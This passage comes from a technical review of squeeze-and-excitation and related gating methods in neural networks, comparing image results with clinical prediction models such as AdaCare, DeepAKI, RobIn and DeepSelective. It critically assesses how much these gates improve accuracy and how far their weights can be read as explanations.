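| Visceral, U-Net | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.881 |

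Position gates did better than channel gates in every row, and using both was only slightly better than using position gates alone. One would expect this for a task that depends on exact location. The improvements over the plain networks were statistically significant, though the brain results come from only 15 test scans.

Channel gates alone made DenseNet worse on some difficult brain structures, including the amygdala and the third and fourth ventricles. Roy and colleagues suspect this is because the structures are small, which is plausible because averaging over the whole image dilutes a small structure's signal. If a structure covers one pixel in a thousand and a filter returns 10 inside it and zero elsewhere, the channel's average is 0.01. The excitation network would receive almost the same input from an empty channel. A small tumour in a large scan would present the same problem.

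### One gate per region

Roberts and colleagues (2026) keep the channel gates but compute a separate set for each region of the image. The block averages each channel within each region, passes every region's list of averages through the same excitation step, and multiplies each pixel by the gates of its region. A channel that detects fur can then have a high gate on the dog and a low one on the carpet. The regions come from one of four sources:

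- a fixed grid, by default two by two
- superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour
- a map from a separate, already trained network, such as the image model DINOv3
- a small network that learns to assign each pixel to regions, in varying degrees, during training

They compared these blocks with older ones on several sets of non-medical photographs. In DUTS the task is to outline the main object, and in PASCAL VOC it is to label 20 kinds of object. Scores for both are mean intersection over union, the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The last column gives the percentage of images classified correctly in the 100-category subset of ImageNet. All values are averages of three runs, with standard deviations.

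| Block | DUTS | PASCAL VOC | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 ± 0.6 | 73.4 ± 0.5 | 72.1 ± 2.0 |
| Standard | 82.4 ± 0.5 | 73.9 ± 0.6 | 76.2 ± 0.6 |
| Concurrent spatial and channel | 82.9 ± 0.2 | 73.1 ± 0.8 | 73.0 ± 0.8 |
| ECA | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 73.6 ± 0.2 | 75.8 ± 0.6 |
| CBAM | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 74.1 ± 0.7 | 75.1 ± 0.5 |
| Grid regions | 83.3 ± 0.5 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 77.3 ± 0.5 |
| Superpixel regions | 83.6 ± 0.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 77.9 ± 0.7 |
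| Learned regions | 84.7 ± 0.6 | 75.1 ± 0.3 | 77.1 ± 0.6 |
| DINOv3 regions | 87.2 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 0.6 | 76.1 ± 0.7 |

All the region blocks in this table compute their gates with ECA's filter, so the fair comparison is with ECA itself, which has one gate per channel for the whole image. On DUTS, the grid and the superpixels did slightly worse than ECA, learned regions did slightly better, and the DINOv3 regions did much better. The DINOv3 regions use knowledge from another network, so their gain may not come from regional gating itself. They also raised the time per image on a graphics card from 2.1 to 24.1 milliseconds. The evidence against using a single gate per channel is stronger in classification, where the grid and the superpixels beat ECA by 1.4 and 2.1 points.

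Using more regions helped only up to a point. With superpixels on DUTS, the score was 83.0 with 8 regions and 81.5 with 500. On ADE20K, a harder dataset with 150 classes, nearly all the blocks, old and new, placed object boundaries less accurately than the plain network did. That loss of accuracy would matter when outlining a tumour for radiotherapy.

CBAM's lead over the standard block also disappears in the table's runs. Concurrent gating did not improve on the plain network on PASCAL VOC, so its advantage may not be general. Neither result contradicts the brain and CT findings, but both are reasons not to expect a published gain to carry over to a new dataset.

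Regional gates are more specific than global ones, but there are more of them. A layer with 256 channels and 8 regions has 2,048 gates per image. The learned regions are easier to show than the gates because they form a picture. In a few successful segmentations, the regions in the deeper layers came to match the objects, while in failed ones they stayed fragmented. Roberts and colleagues treat this only as an observation from examples.

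### Gates that are exactly zero

Sigmoid gates are never exactly zero, so a model with 64 measurements gives the physician 64 weights to consider. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced as an alternative to the softmax, sets many weights to zero. It returns the list of non-negative weights with a sum of one that lies closest to the list of scores. In practice, it subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

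p_i = max(0, z_i − τ)

where z_i is the score of feature i and τ is the value that makes the weights sum to one. To find it, sort the scores from high to low. Then find the largest k for which 1 + k · z₍ₖ₎ exceeds the sum of the top k scores, where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest. The threshold is that sum minus one, divided by k.

For the scores 2, −2, 1 and 0 from the four-channel example, k = 1 passes the test because 1 + 2 exceeds 2, but k = 2 fails because 1 + 2 × 1 does not exceed 2 + 1. So τ = (2 − 1)/1 = 1, and channel 1 gets all the weight. Entmax, a related family of functions, allows settings between softmax and sparsemax. According to *The Explanation Game* (2020), setting its parameter α to 1 gives softmax and setting it to 2 gives sparsemax, and 1.5 is a popular choice.

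| Channel | Score | Sigmoid | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Channel 3 has a high sigmoid gate, but sparsemax gives it a weight of zero. Later layers cannot recover a feature that has been set to zero, though they can amplify one that has been shrunk to a tenth. For a patient with failing kidneys, an infection and malnutrition, a list of only one channel could be badly incomplete. The length of the list also depends on the scale of the scores. If we halve all four scores, sparsemax gives channel 1 a weight of 0.75 and channel 3 a weight of 0.25.

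Zero weights also affect training. When a feature is excluded for a patient, a small change in its score does not change any weight, so that patient's record provides no direct training signal to bring the feature back. When one feature has all the weight, small changes in any of the scores do not change any weight.

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on 570,000 pairs of English sentences, using a network that classified whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy was 82.20% with sparsemax, 82.08% with softmax, 80.84% with sigmoid weights and 80.99% without attention. Sparsity therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task. The poor result for the sigmoid does not apply to squeeze-and-excitation blocks, because this network used the weights to combine many words into one summary, whereas the blocks rescale features that stay separate.

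A short list is easier to read, but it may omit features that the prediction depends on. The network computes the scores from all features, including those that end up with a weight of zero. For example, C-reactive protein may have zero weight and still be the reason albumin's weight is low, so a different C-reactive protein value could change the prediction. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) also found, on three text classification tasks, only a weak relationship between each input word and the internal quantity at the same position, to which the attention weight applies. A short list of internal quantities therefore did not yield a short list of influential words. This objection is weaker for clinical models whose gates act directly on the laboratory values, but it applies fully to gates on learned channels.

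### The choices in brief

| Choice | Reasonable start | Reason to choose otherwise | Effect on reading the gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Average | Brief events or small structures matter: add the maximum | Determines whether gates reflect the usual level or the peak |
| Gate function | Sigmoid | A short list is essential: sparsemax or entmax | Sigmoid gates can all be high; sparsemax weights compete |
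| Hidden layer | r = 16 for hundreds of channels | Few named features: r = 2, or one full matrix | With one hidden value and no biases, all patients get the same ranking |
| Link between features | Every gate depends on all features | Simple gates matter more than interactions: one weight per feature | Each gate becomes a curve of one measurement |
| Position | On the correction | Gates must act on the whole feature: after the addition | On the correction, a gate near zero does not remove the feature |
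| Area covered | Whole image or record | Location matters: position or region gates | Produces maps to display, but more weights to read |

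## Applying the block to patient records

With patient records, modellers can put the gates directly on the measurements, so a physician can read the weight for albumin next to the albumin result. In an image network, users have to guess what each gated channel stands for.

AdaCare is the most fully described design of this kind. Other clinical models apply the block to unnamed channels or use one set of weights for all patients, so their weights have to be interpreted differently.

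### Gates on named measurements

Single values need no squeeze step. For the list of measurements r_t at visit t, the gates and the rescaled record are

u_t = σ(U · ReLU(W · r_t))

r̃_t = u_t ⊙ r_t

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W and U do the work of W₁ and W₂ in the standard block.

Another reason not to average over the whole record is that the average would include visits after t, so a model in training could use the July results to predict risk in May. It would then look more accurate in testing than it could be in a clinic, where the later results do not exist yet.

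The example here is the invented dialysis patient from the first section. *Mortality Prediction with Adaptive Feature Importance Recalibration for Peritoneal Dialysis Patients* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports averages and standard deviations for 656 people on peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen as a filter. The table shows how many standard deviations each of the patient's values is from the average for visits that were not followed by death within a year. Suppose the trained block has two hidden values, h₁ = ReLU(−albumin) and h₂ = ReLU(C-reactive protein), and computes scores of h₁ − 0.5h₂ for albumin, h₂ for C-reactive protein and 0.5h₁ for creatinine.

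| Visit | Measurement | Value | Standardised | Gate | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Albumin | 34 | −0.89 | 0.71 | −0.63 |
| May | C-reactive protein | 4 | −0.28 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| May | Creatinine | 830 | −0.14 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| July | Albumin | 31 | −1.58 | 0.41 | −0.65 |
| July | C-reactive protein | 62 | 3.87 | 0.98 | 3.79 |
| July | Creatinine | 860 | −0.03 | 0.69 | −0.02 |

Albumin falls further between May and July, but the infection lowers the albumin gate, so the network passes on almost the same value at both visits. The gates vary between a patient's visits as well as between patients.

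In the same 656 patients, albumin was missing at 25% of visits and body weight at 41%, and the researchers filled the gaps with the most recent earlier value. At roughly one visit in four, the albumin gate therefore multiplies an old result, and a display for physicians ought to mark that result as old.

### How AdaCare works

AdaCare combines the latest measurements with features that describe how they have changed. Ma and colleagues argue for using both because a model that relied only on the latest record would overreact to errors and missing values, while one that relied only on the history would be slow to raise an alarm.

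```
visits up to t ─> convolutions at three time scales ─> gate ─┐

├─> GRU ─> risk
visit t ─────────────────────────────────────────────> gate ─┘
```

The convolutions are dilated, which means that their filters skip visits. Each filter covers two visits that lie k visits apart. For a single measurement, its output at visit t is

d_t = a · r_{t−k} + b · r_t

where training sets a and b. For the kidney patients, k is 1, 2 or 3. With a = −1 and b = 1, the filter computes the change since the earlier visit. For the July visit this gives:

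| Gap k | Compared with | Change in albumin | Change in C-reactive protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May | −3 | 58 |
| 2 | March | −5 | 57 |
| 3 | January | −7 | 58 |

The slow decline in albumin becomes clearer as the gap widens, while the sudden rise in C-reactive protein is just as large over one interval as over three. The real patients had visits about every 2.7 months on average, so the three gaps cover roughly 3, 5 and 8 months. For intensive-care records, Ma and colleagues used gaps of 1, 3 and 5 records.

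Each of the three gaps has 64 filters, which makes 192 channels. A second gate, with its own matrices, rescales these channels at every visit. Ma and colleagues intended it to give more weight to the long gaps in patients with chronic disease and to the short gaps in patients with acute disease. However, because the filters mix measurements, a physician cannot interpret a high weight on, say, channel 117 without further analysis.

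The model joins the two rescaled lists and passes them to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which updates a running summary h_t after each visit. The summary has 64 numbers for the kidney patients and 128 for the intensive-care patients. At every visit, the model computes a new risk estimate, σ(W_y · h_t + b).

Only the gate on the raw record has weights that correspond to named measurements, and it controls only one of the routes by which albumin affects the prediction. The convolutions receive the albumin values before any gate rescales them. The GRU's summary also carries information from earlier visits, and albumin helps set the gates of the other measurements. An albumin gate of zero in July would therefore block the July value's direct route but would not remove albumin from the prediction. The gate on the raw record is also the smaller of the two. With a reduction ratio of 2, which Ma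 and colleagues used for the kidney data, a gate for 16 measurements has 256 parameters and the gate for the 192 channels has 36,864.

### Running the model

PyHealth, an open software library for clinical prediction, includes a version of AdaCare. Its code defines an averaging layer for the gates but never calls it, so the gates are computed visit by visit, as the equations require. Where a record has no visit far enough back, the code fills in zeros. If the measurements are standardised, zero is the average value, so the first "change" in a patient's record is the difference from the average patient.

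Several details of this version affect anyone who wants to show the weights:

- **Output.** The layer that computes the gates returns them, but the complete model leaves them out of its results, although its documentation lists them. A user has to call the layer directly or change the code.
- **Diagnosis codes.** The library first turns each code into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers by default. The gates then apply to these numbers and not to the diagnoses. The documentation advises against embeddings for this reason, but the code requires them for diagnosis codes.
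- **Time scales.** The gaps are fixed at 1, 3 and 5, so reproducing the kidney model means editing the code.
- **Sparsemax.** For records with more than one visit, the code groups the scores in the wrong order. With two measurements and two visits, the two albumin weights sum to one, when the weights of albumin and C-reactive protein at the same visit should. The weight at the first visit then depends on the second.

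### How much accuracy the gates add

Ma and colleagues tested AdaCare on two datasets. To predict death within 24 hours, they used 3,431,622 records of 41,602 patients from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, and set aside 15% of the patients for testing.

The other dataset came from a single hospital and covered 656 patients with end-stage kidney disease and 13,091 visits. The task was to predict death within 12 months. Ma and colleagues counted 1,196 visits as positive and 10,804 as negative, leaving out 1,091. The 2023 paper by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, which has the same counts, explains such omissions. It excludes the last year of follow-up for survivors, because nobody knows whether they died soon afterwards, and visits between one and two years before a death, because the patient's condition at that time is uncertain. The second exclusion probably makes the task easier than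 it would be in a clinic, where physicians cannot set aside borderline patients.

Ma and colleagues trained versions of AdaCare with some parts removed to find out what each part contributed. The table gives the AUPRC in per cent, with standard deviations. Random guessing would give about 10% on the kidney data and 4.2% on the intensive care data.

| Version | Kidney patients | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
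| GRU alone | 27.14 ± 2.5 | 27.84 ± 0.3 |
| GRU with gate on the raw record | 27.66 ± 2.5 | 28.11 ± 0.2 |
| GRU with convolutions | 30.77 ± 2.1 | 28.37 ± 0.3 |
| Convolutions and gates, sparsemax on the raw record | 30.98 ± 2.5 | 28.95 ± 0.4 |
| Convolutions and gates, sigmoid (full AdaCare) | 31.79 ± 2.0 | 30.37 ± 0.4 |

On the kidney data, the full model gains 4.65 points over the GRU, and the convolutions alone account for 3.63 of them. Adding gates to the convolutions brings the other 1.02 points, or 22% of the total gain. Adding the gate to the plain GRU brings 0.52 points. Both gains from gating are well below the standard deviations. If the standard deviations describe the spread over the ten rounds of cross-validation, the uncertainty of a difference between two averages is about 0.9 points, so the kidney data do not show that the gates help. By AUROC, the GRU with the gate but no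 convolutions did worse than the plain GRU, at 79.64% compared with 80.66%.

On the intensive-care data, by contrast, the full model gains 2.53 points. The convolutions alone add 0.53, and the gates add another 2.00, which is 79% of the total gain and about five standard deviations. The gate without convolutions adds only 0.27, so the gates seem to help mainly when there are convolutional channels to rescale. Ma and colleagues had expected this, because filters at three time scales produce many redundant channels that a gate can suppress.

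Two things weaken the intensive-care result. The standard deviations come from resampling the test patients 1,000 times, so they do not include the variation from retraining the model. It is also unclear which gate produced the gain. Ma and colleagues label their versions by whether they include the gate on the raw record, but they do not say whether the version with convolutions alone keeps the gate on the channels. If it does not, much of the 2.00-point gain may come from the channel gate, whose weights physicians cannot interpret. Only the version without convolutions tests the raw-record gate by itself, and there the gate adds 0.52 and 0.27 points.

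Replacing the sigmoid with sparsemax on the raw record lowers performance by 0.81 points on the kidney data, which is within the noise, and by 1.42 points on the intensive care data, which exceeds the noise. In intensive care, the sigmoid gates add 2.00 points, while the sparsemax gates add only 0.58.

The paper's headline figures are relative improvements of 14.2% and 9.1% over the best earlier model, or 3.95 and 2.53 points in absolute terms. These figures compare the whole of AdaCare with other models, so the improvements should not be credited to the gates.

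### Average weights and causes of death

A single patient's weights can look convincing by chance. Ma and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of the raw measurements over the kidney patients in the validation sets, separately for each cause of death. They report three main patterns:

- Albumin had high weights overall and especially in patients who died of peritonitis related to dialysis. Earlier medical studies had linked low or falling albumin to inflammation and fluid overload.
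- Urea had high weights in deaths from gastrointestinal disease and from cachexia, a severe wasting of the body. Low or falling urea can be a sign that a patient eats too little protein.
- Chloride had high weights in deaths from cachexia and infection. Medical research had not fully explored this link, and Ma and colleagues present it as a finding of interest to specialists.

Only 261 of the 656 patients died, so the average for each cause of death comes from a small group. AdaCare was also not trained to predict causes of death, so the averages only show which measurements got high weights in patients who later died of each cause. A high chloride weight before deaths from infection could reflect something else these patients had in common, such as a long illness, even if chloride has nothing to do with infection.

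The 12 practitioners who reviewed the weights had between 5 and 15 years of experience. The paper gives no score for the agreement it reports. It also does not describe what the practitioners saw or specify whether they judged individual patients or the averages, and it refers readers to the project's code repository for details. It would help to know whether they also rated shuffled weights or weights from another model, because most physicians would probably agree that albumin matters in kidney failure, whichever model produced the weight.

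### A later model on the same patients

The 2023 paper by Ma, Zhang and colleagues provides a partial check because it describes another model, AICare, for what appear to be the same 656 patients. AICare first extracts patterns from the history of the measurements in several separate channels. It then compresses these patterns, together with age, sex, height and diabetes, into a summary of the patient's overall condition, and uses the summary to set a weight for each measurement. This is the same principle as squeeze-and-excitation, but each weight applies to a measurement's history, not just its latest value.

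Albumin and chloride are among the most important measurements in both models, but the links to causes of death differ. AdaCare linked albumin especially to peritonitis, whereas AICare linked it to gastrointestinal disease and peripheral vascular disease. AICare linked peritonitis to systolic blood pressure instead. A link is not yet a medical finding if changing the architecture can move it from one disease to another in the same patients.

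AICare's researchers also plotted each measurement's weight against its value. Albumin gave a V-shaped curve with its lowest point at 32 g/L. Predicted risk increased as albumin fell below that level and decreased as albumin rose above it, so a high albumin weight can accompany either a higher or a lower predicted risk. Systolic blood pressure gave an L-shaped curve, with almost no weight above 130 mmHg.

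The paper uses these curves to give advice, such as raising systolic pressure to at least 130 mmHg in most patients. The data do not support this advice. Low blood pressure can be a consequence of heart failure or other serious illness, and raising it would then not remove the cause of the risk. The curves describe only how the model uses a measurement, so a study of treatment would be needed to show what happens when a physician changes that measurement.

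AICare reached an AUPRC of 47.2%, compared with 31.79% for AdaCare, but these figures don't show which model is better. The later AICare paper does not include AdaCare in its main comparison, and its plain GRU also scored much higher than the one in the AdaCare paper, at 42.2% compared with 27.14%. This 15-point gap must come from differences in data preparation, training or evaluation, and it is about three times the gain that either paper reports for its own model over the GRU. The AICare paper's standard deviations are also larger, at 7.5 points for AICare and 10.9 for the GRU.

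A version of AICare is now in use in hospitals. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which shows kidney specialists and obstetricians a patient's risk over time and a list of measurements with importance scores. Its prediction model is adapted from ConCare, another model from the group behind AdaCare. In early interviews, clinicians had rejected models that gave only a risk score, because they wanted to check the course of the illness as well as its current state. The developers therefore dropped simpler networks and tree-based models for one that follows measurements over time.

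### Gates on learned channels

A modeller can also use the block only to improve accuracy and explain the predictions by other means. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a deep interpretable network*, did this with DeepAKI, which predicts acute kidney injury in intensive care. Every six hours, the model uses the previous 24 hours of data to estimate the risk of kidney injury in the next 24.

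DeepAKI resembles the image networks more closely than AdaCare does. Its 152 inputs include vital signs, laboratory values, recent changes and indicators of whether staff had taken a measurement. They pass through one dilated convolution and then three residual units, each of which applies two more convolutions and a squeeze-and-excitation block before adding the shortcut. Every convolution has 64 filters, so the three blocks produce 192 gates for each prediction. None of these gates corresponds to a named measurement, and Yang and colleagues do not present them as explanations.

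They use integrated gradients instead, a method that compares the patient with a reference patient, called the baseline. It moves all inputs gradually from the baseline b to the patient's values v and adds up how strongly the output f responds to each input along the way:

φᵢ = (vᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂vᵢ (b + α(v − b)) dα

The result φᵢ is the signed contribution of input i. The contributions add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's. Yang and colleagues averaged over patients drawn from the development data so that the result would not depend on one choice of baseline.

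A toy model shows how integrated gradients differs from reading the gate. Let the output be g · a, where a is standardised albumin and g is a gate that equals a measure of inflammation between 0 and 1. For a patient with a = −1.5 and g = 0.8, the output is −1.2. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assigns −0.6 to albumin and −0.6 to inflammation. A display of the gate would show 0.8 next to albumin, but not that the 0.8 came from inflammation or that the combined effect was negative.

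DeepAKI estimated a 71.6% risk of acute kidney injury for one 71-year-old man with chronic kidney disease and diabetes, a day before the injury began. The largest contributions to that estimate included a rise in creatinine from 3.1 to 3.3 mg/dL, a rise in urea nitrogen and a steady fall in urine output. A physician can check each of these against the chart.

Yang and colleagues tested the model at the hospital that had supplied the training data and on two outside databases:

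| Test data | Patients | AUROC, DeepAKI | AUROC, logistic regression | False alarms per true alarm, DeepAKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Boston hospital | 3,175 | 0.799 | 0.759 | 1.5 |
| Many US hospitals | 3,025 | 0.763 | 0.712 | 2.3 |
| One Chinese hospital | 2,625 | 0.676 | 0.660 | 5.8 |

The false-alarm figures use a threshold that detects 75% of the positive time windows. DeepAKI had the highest AUROC on all three test sets, but its lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.040 to 0.016 in the Chinese hospital. Yang and colleagues did not train the network without its squeeze-and-excitation blocks, so the results don't show what the blocks contribute.

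The explanations did help find a fault. One of the most important inputs was the indicator of whether staff had recorded urine output. This indicator carried information about the patient in the Boston data, but it was nearly constant in the Chinese hospital, where staff recorded urine output almost every hour. When the researchers removed all 34 such indicators and retrained the model, the AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.692 in the Chinese hospital but fell from 0.799 to 0.787 and from 0.763 to 0.748 in the other two datasets. The 192 gates could not have led the researchers directly to the urine output indicator, because none of the gates corresponds to that input.

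Choi, Cui and colleagues (2024) also put the block on learned features in *N2GNet tracks gait performance from subthalamic neural signals in Parkinson's disease*, but they did test the network without it. Their model uses signals from electrodes in the brains of 18 people with Parkinson's disease to estimate how strongly they shift their weight while stepping in place. As in AdaCare, the block leaves out the average over time and uses the same matrices to compute new gates at every time step.

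The average error on the test visits, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.174 with the block and 0.183 without it. Removing either of two other parts raised the error more, to 0.231 for the recurrent part and 0.198 for a step that compares signal features with one another. Errors also varied between patients with a standard deviation of 0.089, far more than the 0.009 difference the block made. To explain the model, Choi and colleagues fed it one frequency band at a time and measured how much its output varied. They warn that a band with a large effect may not be closely related to gait, since the network may use it only as a reference for other bands.

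### One set of weights for all patients

AdaCare's weights change with every patient and visit. A model can also give each measurement a single weight that applies to everyone. Organisciak, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *RobIn*, arrived at such a design by changing the squeeze step. Their model helps to diagnose schizophrenia from 31 observations, such as speech, mood and concentration, that psychiatrists made during one session. Each observation is a single number, so there are no positions to average over. They averaged over patients instead:

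c_j = (1/b) · Σᵢ a_ij

Here a_ij is the value of observation j for patient i, and b is the number of patients in the batch, the group the network processes together in one training step. The usual two layers then turn these averages into gates. If three patients in a batch have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for concentration, the block receives their average, 0.5, and all three get the same weight.

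Organisciak and colleagues report that the weights are identical for all test patients. A hospital that uses such a model has to make sure they stay identical, because if its software applied the formula to one patient at a time, the batch average would be that patient's own values and the weights would differ between patients. The averages also have no clear meaning for observations such as speech, because they depend on how the researchers numbered categories like "normal", "mute" and "incoherent" and on their use of −1 for missing values.

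Speech received the highest weights, followed by past medical history, concentration, short-term memory and brain-wave recordings. No observation had a very low weight. Such a list can describe the model in general, but it cannot explain why one patient received the diagnosis and another did not. To explain individual diagnoses, RobIn has a second component, self-attention, which computes how strongly each of a patient's observations draws on every other. The network feeds the self-attention result into each later layer.

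The data came from 151 patients at a hospital in Lagos, of whom 97 had schizophrenia and 54 had other conditions. The researchers tested the model by tenfold cross-validation and by training on half the patients and testing on the other half, 25 times. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 95% confidence intervals, and the error counts are calculated from the first accuracy column.

| Model | Tenfold accuracy | Errors among 151 | Accuracy when trained on half |
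|---|---|---|---|
| Network with one layer | 91.33 ± 3.63 | 13 | 84.43 ± 1.80 |
| Network with four layers | 92.00 ± 2.70 | 12 | 84.69 ± 2.30 |
| Decision tree | 96.00 ± 3.31 | 6 | 85.49 ± 1.85 |
| Four layers with squeeze-and-excitation | 96.67 ± 2.91 | 5 | 85.97 ± 1.69 |
| Self-attention only | 96.67 ± 3.33 | 5 | 86.40 ± 1.82 |
| RobIn (both) | 98.00 ± 2.30 | 3 | 86.45 ± 1.46 |

In cross-validation, squeeze-and-excitation seems to remove seven of the four-layer network's twelve errors. When the models are trained on half of the data, the gain shrinks from 4.67 points to 1.28, and the intervals overlap widely. A decision tree, which anyone can read, makes only about one more error than the network with squeeze-and-excitation. Organisciak and colleagues tuned every model by hand and reported its best result, which tends to make all the figures too high. The psychiatrists had also used the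 same observations to reach their diagnoses, so the model may partly be reconstructing how they applied the diagnostic criteria.

Organisciak and colleagues argue for fixed weights mainly on the grounds of robustness. They added random noise to the test data, deleted values, or did both. With noise of variance 0.2 on values scaled between 0 and 1, RobIn's AUROC fell by 0.088 and the decision tree's by 0.186. When they added noise of variance 1/3 and deleted a third of the values, RobIn reached an AUROC of 0.629 and the network with squeeze-and-excitation alone reached 0.601. Performance fell least for these two models in all the tests, which the researchers attribute to the fixed weights.

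That explanation is reasonable, because a noisy value cannot disturb a weight that does not depend on it. In AdaCare, a false C-reactive protein result would also change the gate for albumin. But the researchers did not test a version with separate weights for each patient, so the benefit could come from some other effect of the block on training. An AUROC of 0.629 is also too low for clinical use, even if it compares well with the alternatives.

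### Gates that select features

Fixed weights can also select which measurements a model uses. *DeepSelective* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives each input one trainable weight and converts these weights into probabilities that sum to one. The model keeps the smallest set of inputs whose probabilities add up to at least 0.5 and sets the rest to zero. If four inputs have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it keeps the first two.

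A choice between keeping and dropping an input gives training no gradual slope to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights and then applies a softmax:

pᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + nᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + nⱼ)/τ)

where πᵢ is the weight of input i and nᵢ is the noise. When the temperature τ is close to zero, nearly all the probability falls on one input, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly. The model adjusts τ during training according to its errors. The weights do not depend on the patient's values, so the selection does not adapt to the individual patient.

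This gate can support a stronger claim than a sigmoid gate about which inputs affect a prediction, because an input set to zero cannot affect the later layers. AdaCare's convolutions, by contrast, still receive every measurement. After the selection, DeepSelective compresses the remaining inputs with a transformer and combines the results through a sigmoid gate on unnamed quantities. A reader can therefore tell which inputs the model could use, but not how it used them for a given patient.

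The paper lists seven features selected for predicting death in hospital from MIMIC-III data. Five of them come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses, so the seven features represent fewer than seven separate findings. Another is labelled "mask→Glucose", which the paper describes as critical for assessing metabolism. In the usual preparation of this dataset, a mask records whether staff measured a value, not the value itself. The model may therefore be using the decision to order a glucose test, just as DeepAKI used the recording of urine output.

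DeepSelective reached an AUPRC of 32.03% for predicting death within 24 hours, compared with 30.37% for AdaCare. The figures for AdaCare and four other models exactly match those in the 2019 paper, including the standard deviations, so Zhang and colleagues apparently copied them rather than retraining the models. The two GRU results on the kidney data differed by 15 points, so a difference of 1.66 points between separate experiments is weak evidence that DeepSelective predicts better than AdaCare.

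Their test of the model's parts also suggests that the selection is not the main source of its accuracy. For death in hospital, removing the transformer part lowered the AUPRC from 56.27% to 47.81%, below the GRU's 49.89% in the same table. Removing the selection lowered it less. The selection may still be worth having, since a model that needs fewer measurements is easier to check and run.

The choice between fixed and individual weights depends on who will read them. A hospital committee approving a model can examine one list of fixed weights in advance and compare it with medical knowledge, and a laboratory error does not change the list. The list is of little use at the bedside, where the physician already knows that albumin matters in general and wants to know whether it matters for this patient. Individual weights at least address that question, but they are harder to approve in advance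 because every visit produces new ones. Modellers who need both can plot each measurement's weight against its value, as the AICare researchers did, and look for values where the curve makes no medical sense.

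## Checking whether re-weighting improves prediction

Hu, Shen and Sun found that adding squeeze-and-excitation blocks improved the accuracy of every network they tested on ImageNet. The evidence from medicine is weaker, because many published gains are no larger than the variation between training runs, and in some experiments the blocks made predictions worse.

### The evidence from ImageNet

*Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and Sun) compares ten published networks with and without the blocks, using the same training scheme for both versions. The table gives the top-1 error in per cent for six of the networks.

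| Network | Without blocks | With blocks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.80 | 23.29 | 1.51 |
| ResNet-101 | 23.17 | 22.38 | 0.79 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.18 | 20.70 | 0.48 |
| VGG-16 | 27.02 | 25.22 | 1.80 |
| MobileNet | 28.4 | 25.3 | 3.1 |
| ShuffleNet | 32.6 | 31.0 | 1.6 |

ResNet-50 with the blocks was nearly as accurate as the plain ResNet-101, which needs about twice the computation. The 1.51-point reduction in error means that 755 fewer of the 50,000 validation images were misclassified, far more than the random choice of images could explain. The variation between runs is unknown, but the blocks improved the results in all ten comparisons, which would have a chance of about 1 in 1,000 if they had no effect. The blocks also helped with other tasks, including detecting objects in photographs.

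The size of the gain depends on the training, however. When Hu, Shen and Sun trained ResNet-50 for longer in their design comparisons, its error fell both with and without the block, and the gap shrank from 1.51 percentage points to 1.02. Retraining the plain MobileNet also reduced its error from the published 29.4% to 28.4%. If they had used the published figure, the block would have appeared to reduce error by 4.1 points instead of 3.1.

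The 2017 competition win is weaker evidence for the block than these paired comparisons, because the winning entry also combined several networks and averaged predictions over different sizes and sections of each image. Both steps usually reduce errors even without the block.

Some later designs kept the block. *A review of lightweight convolutional neural networks for ultrasound signal classification* describes it as part of MobileNetV3, a network for phones and other small devices. *Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound Images with Conformal Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) notes that EfficientNet-B5 includes the blocks in its building units. Image transformers such as DeiT dropped both the blocks and the convolutions, and use softmax attention between image patches.

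This history complicates medical comparisons. All versions of EfficientNet share a basic design that already includes many squeeze-and-excitation blocks, so a researcher who "adds" squeeze-and-excitation to one of them is only testing the effect of a few more blocks.

### A test on three kinds of medical image

*A survey on attention mechanisms for medical applications*, by Gonçalves and colleagues, is the most direct challenge to the block's reputation in medicine. They trained three versions each of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50: plain, with squeeze-and-excitation, and with CBAM, which adds gates for positions. They also trained a small DeiT. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet.

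| Dataset | Task | Training images | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS2019 | Diabetic retinopathy or normal retina | 2,334 | 23 |
| ISIC2020 | Malignant or benign skin lesion | 19,593 | 196 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Fluid around the lungs or normal chest X-ray | 61,203 | 612 |

Gonçalves and colleagues trained every network on 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the images. Several networks with attention were less accurate than their plain versions. The plain convolutional networks often did better when data were scarce, which is when one might expect the gates to help most if they help a network find the relevant features. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that attention does not always help, and that the small gains in the literature need proper statistical tests because training is partly random. They also compared the networks' saliency maps, which concern explanation rather than accuracy.

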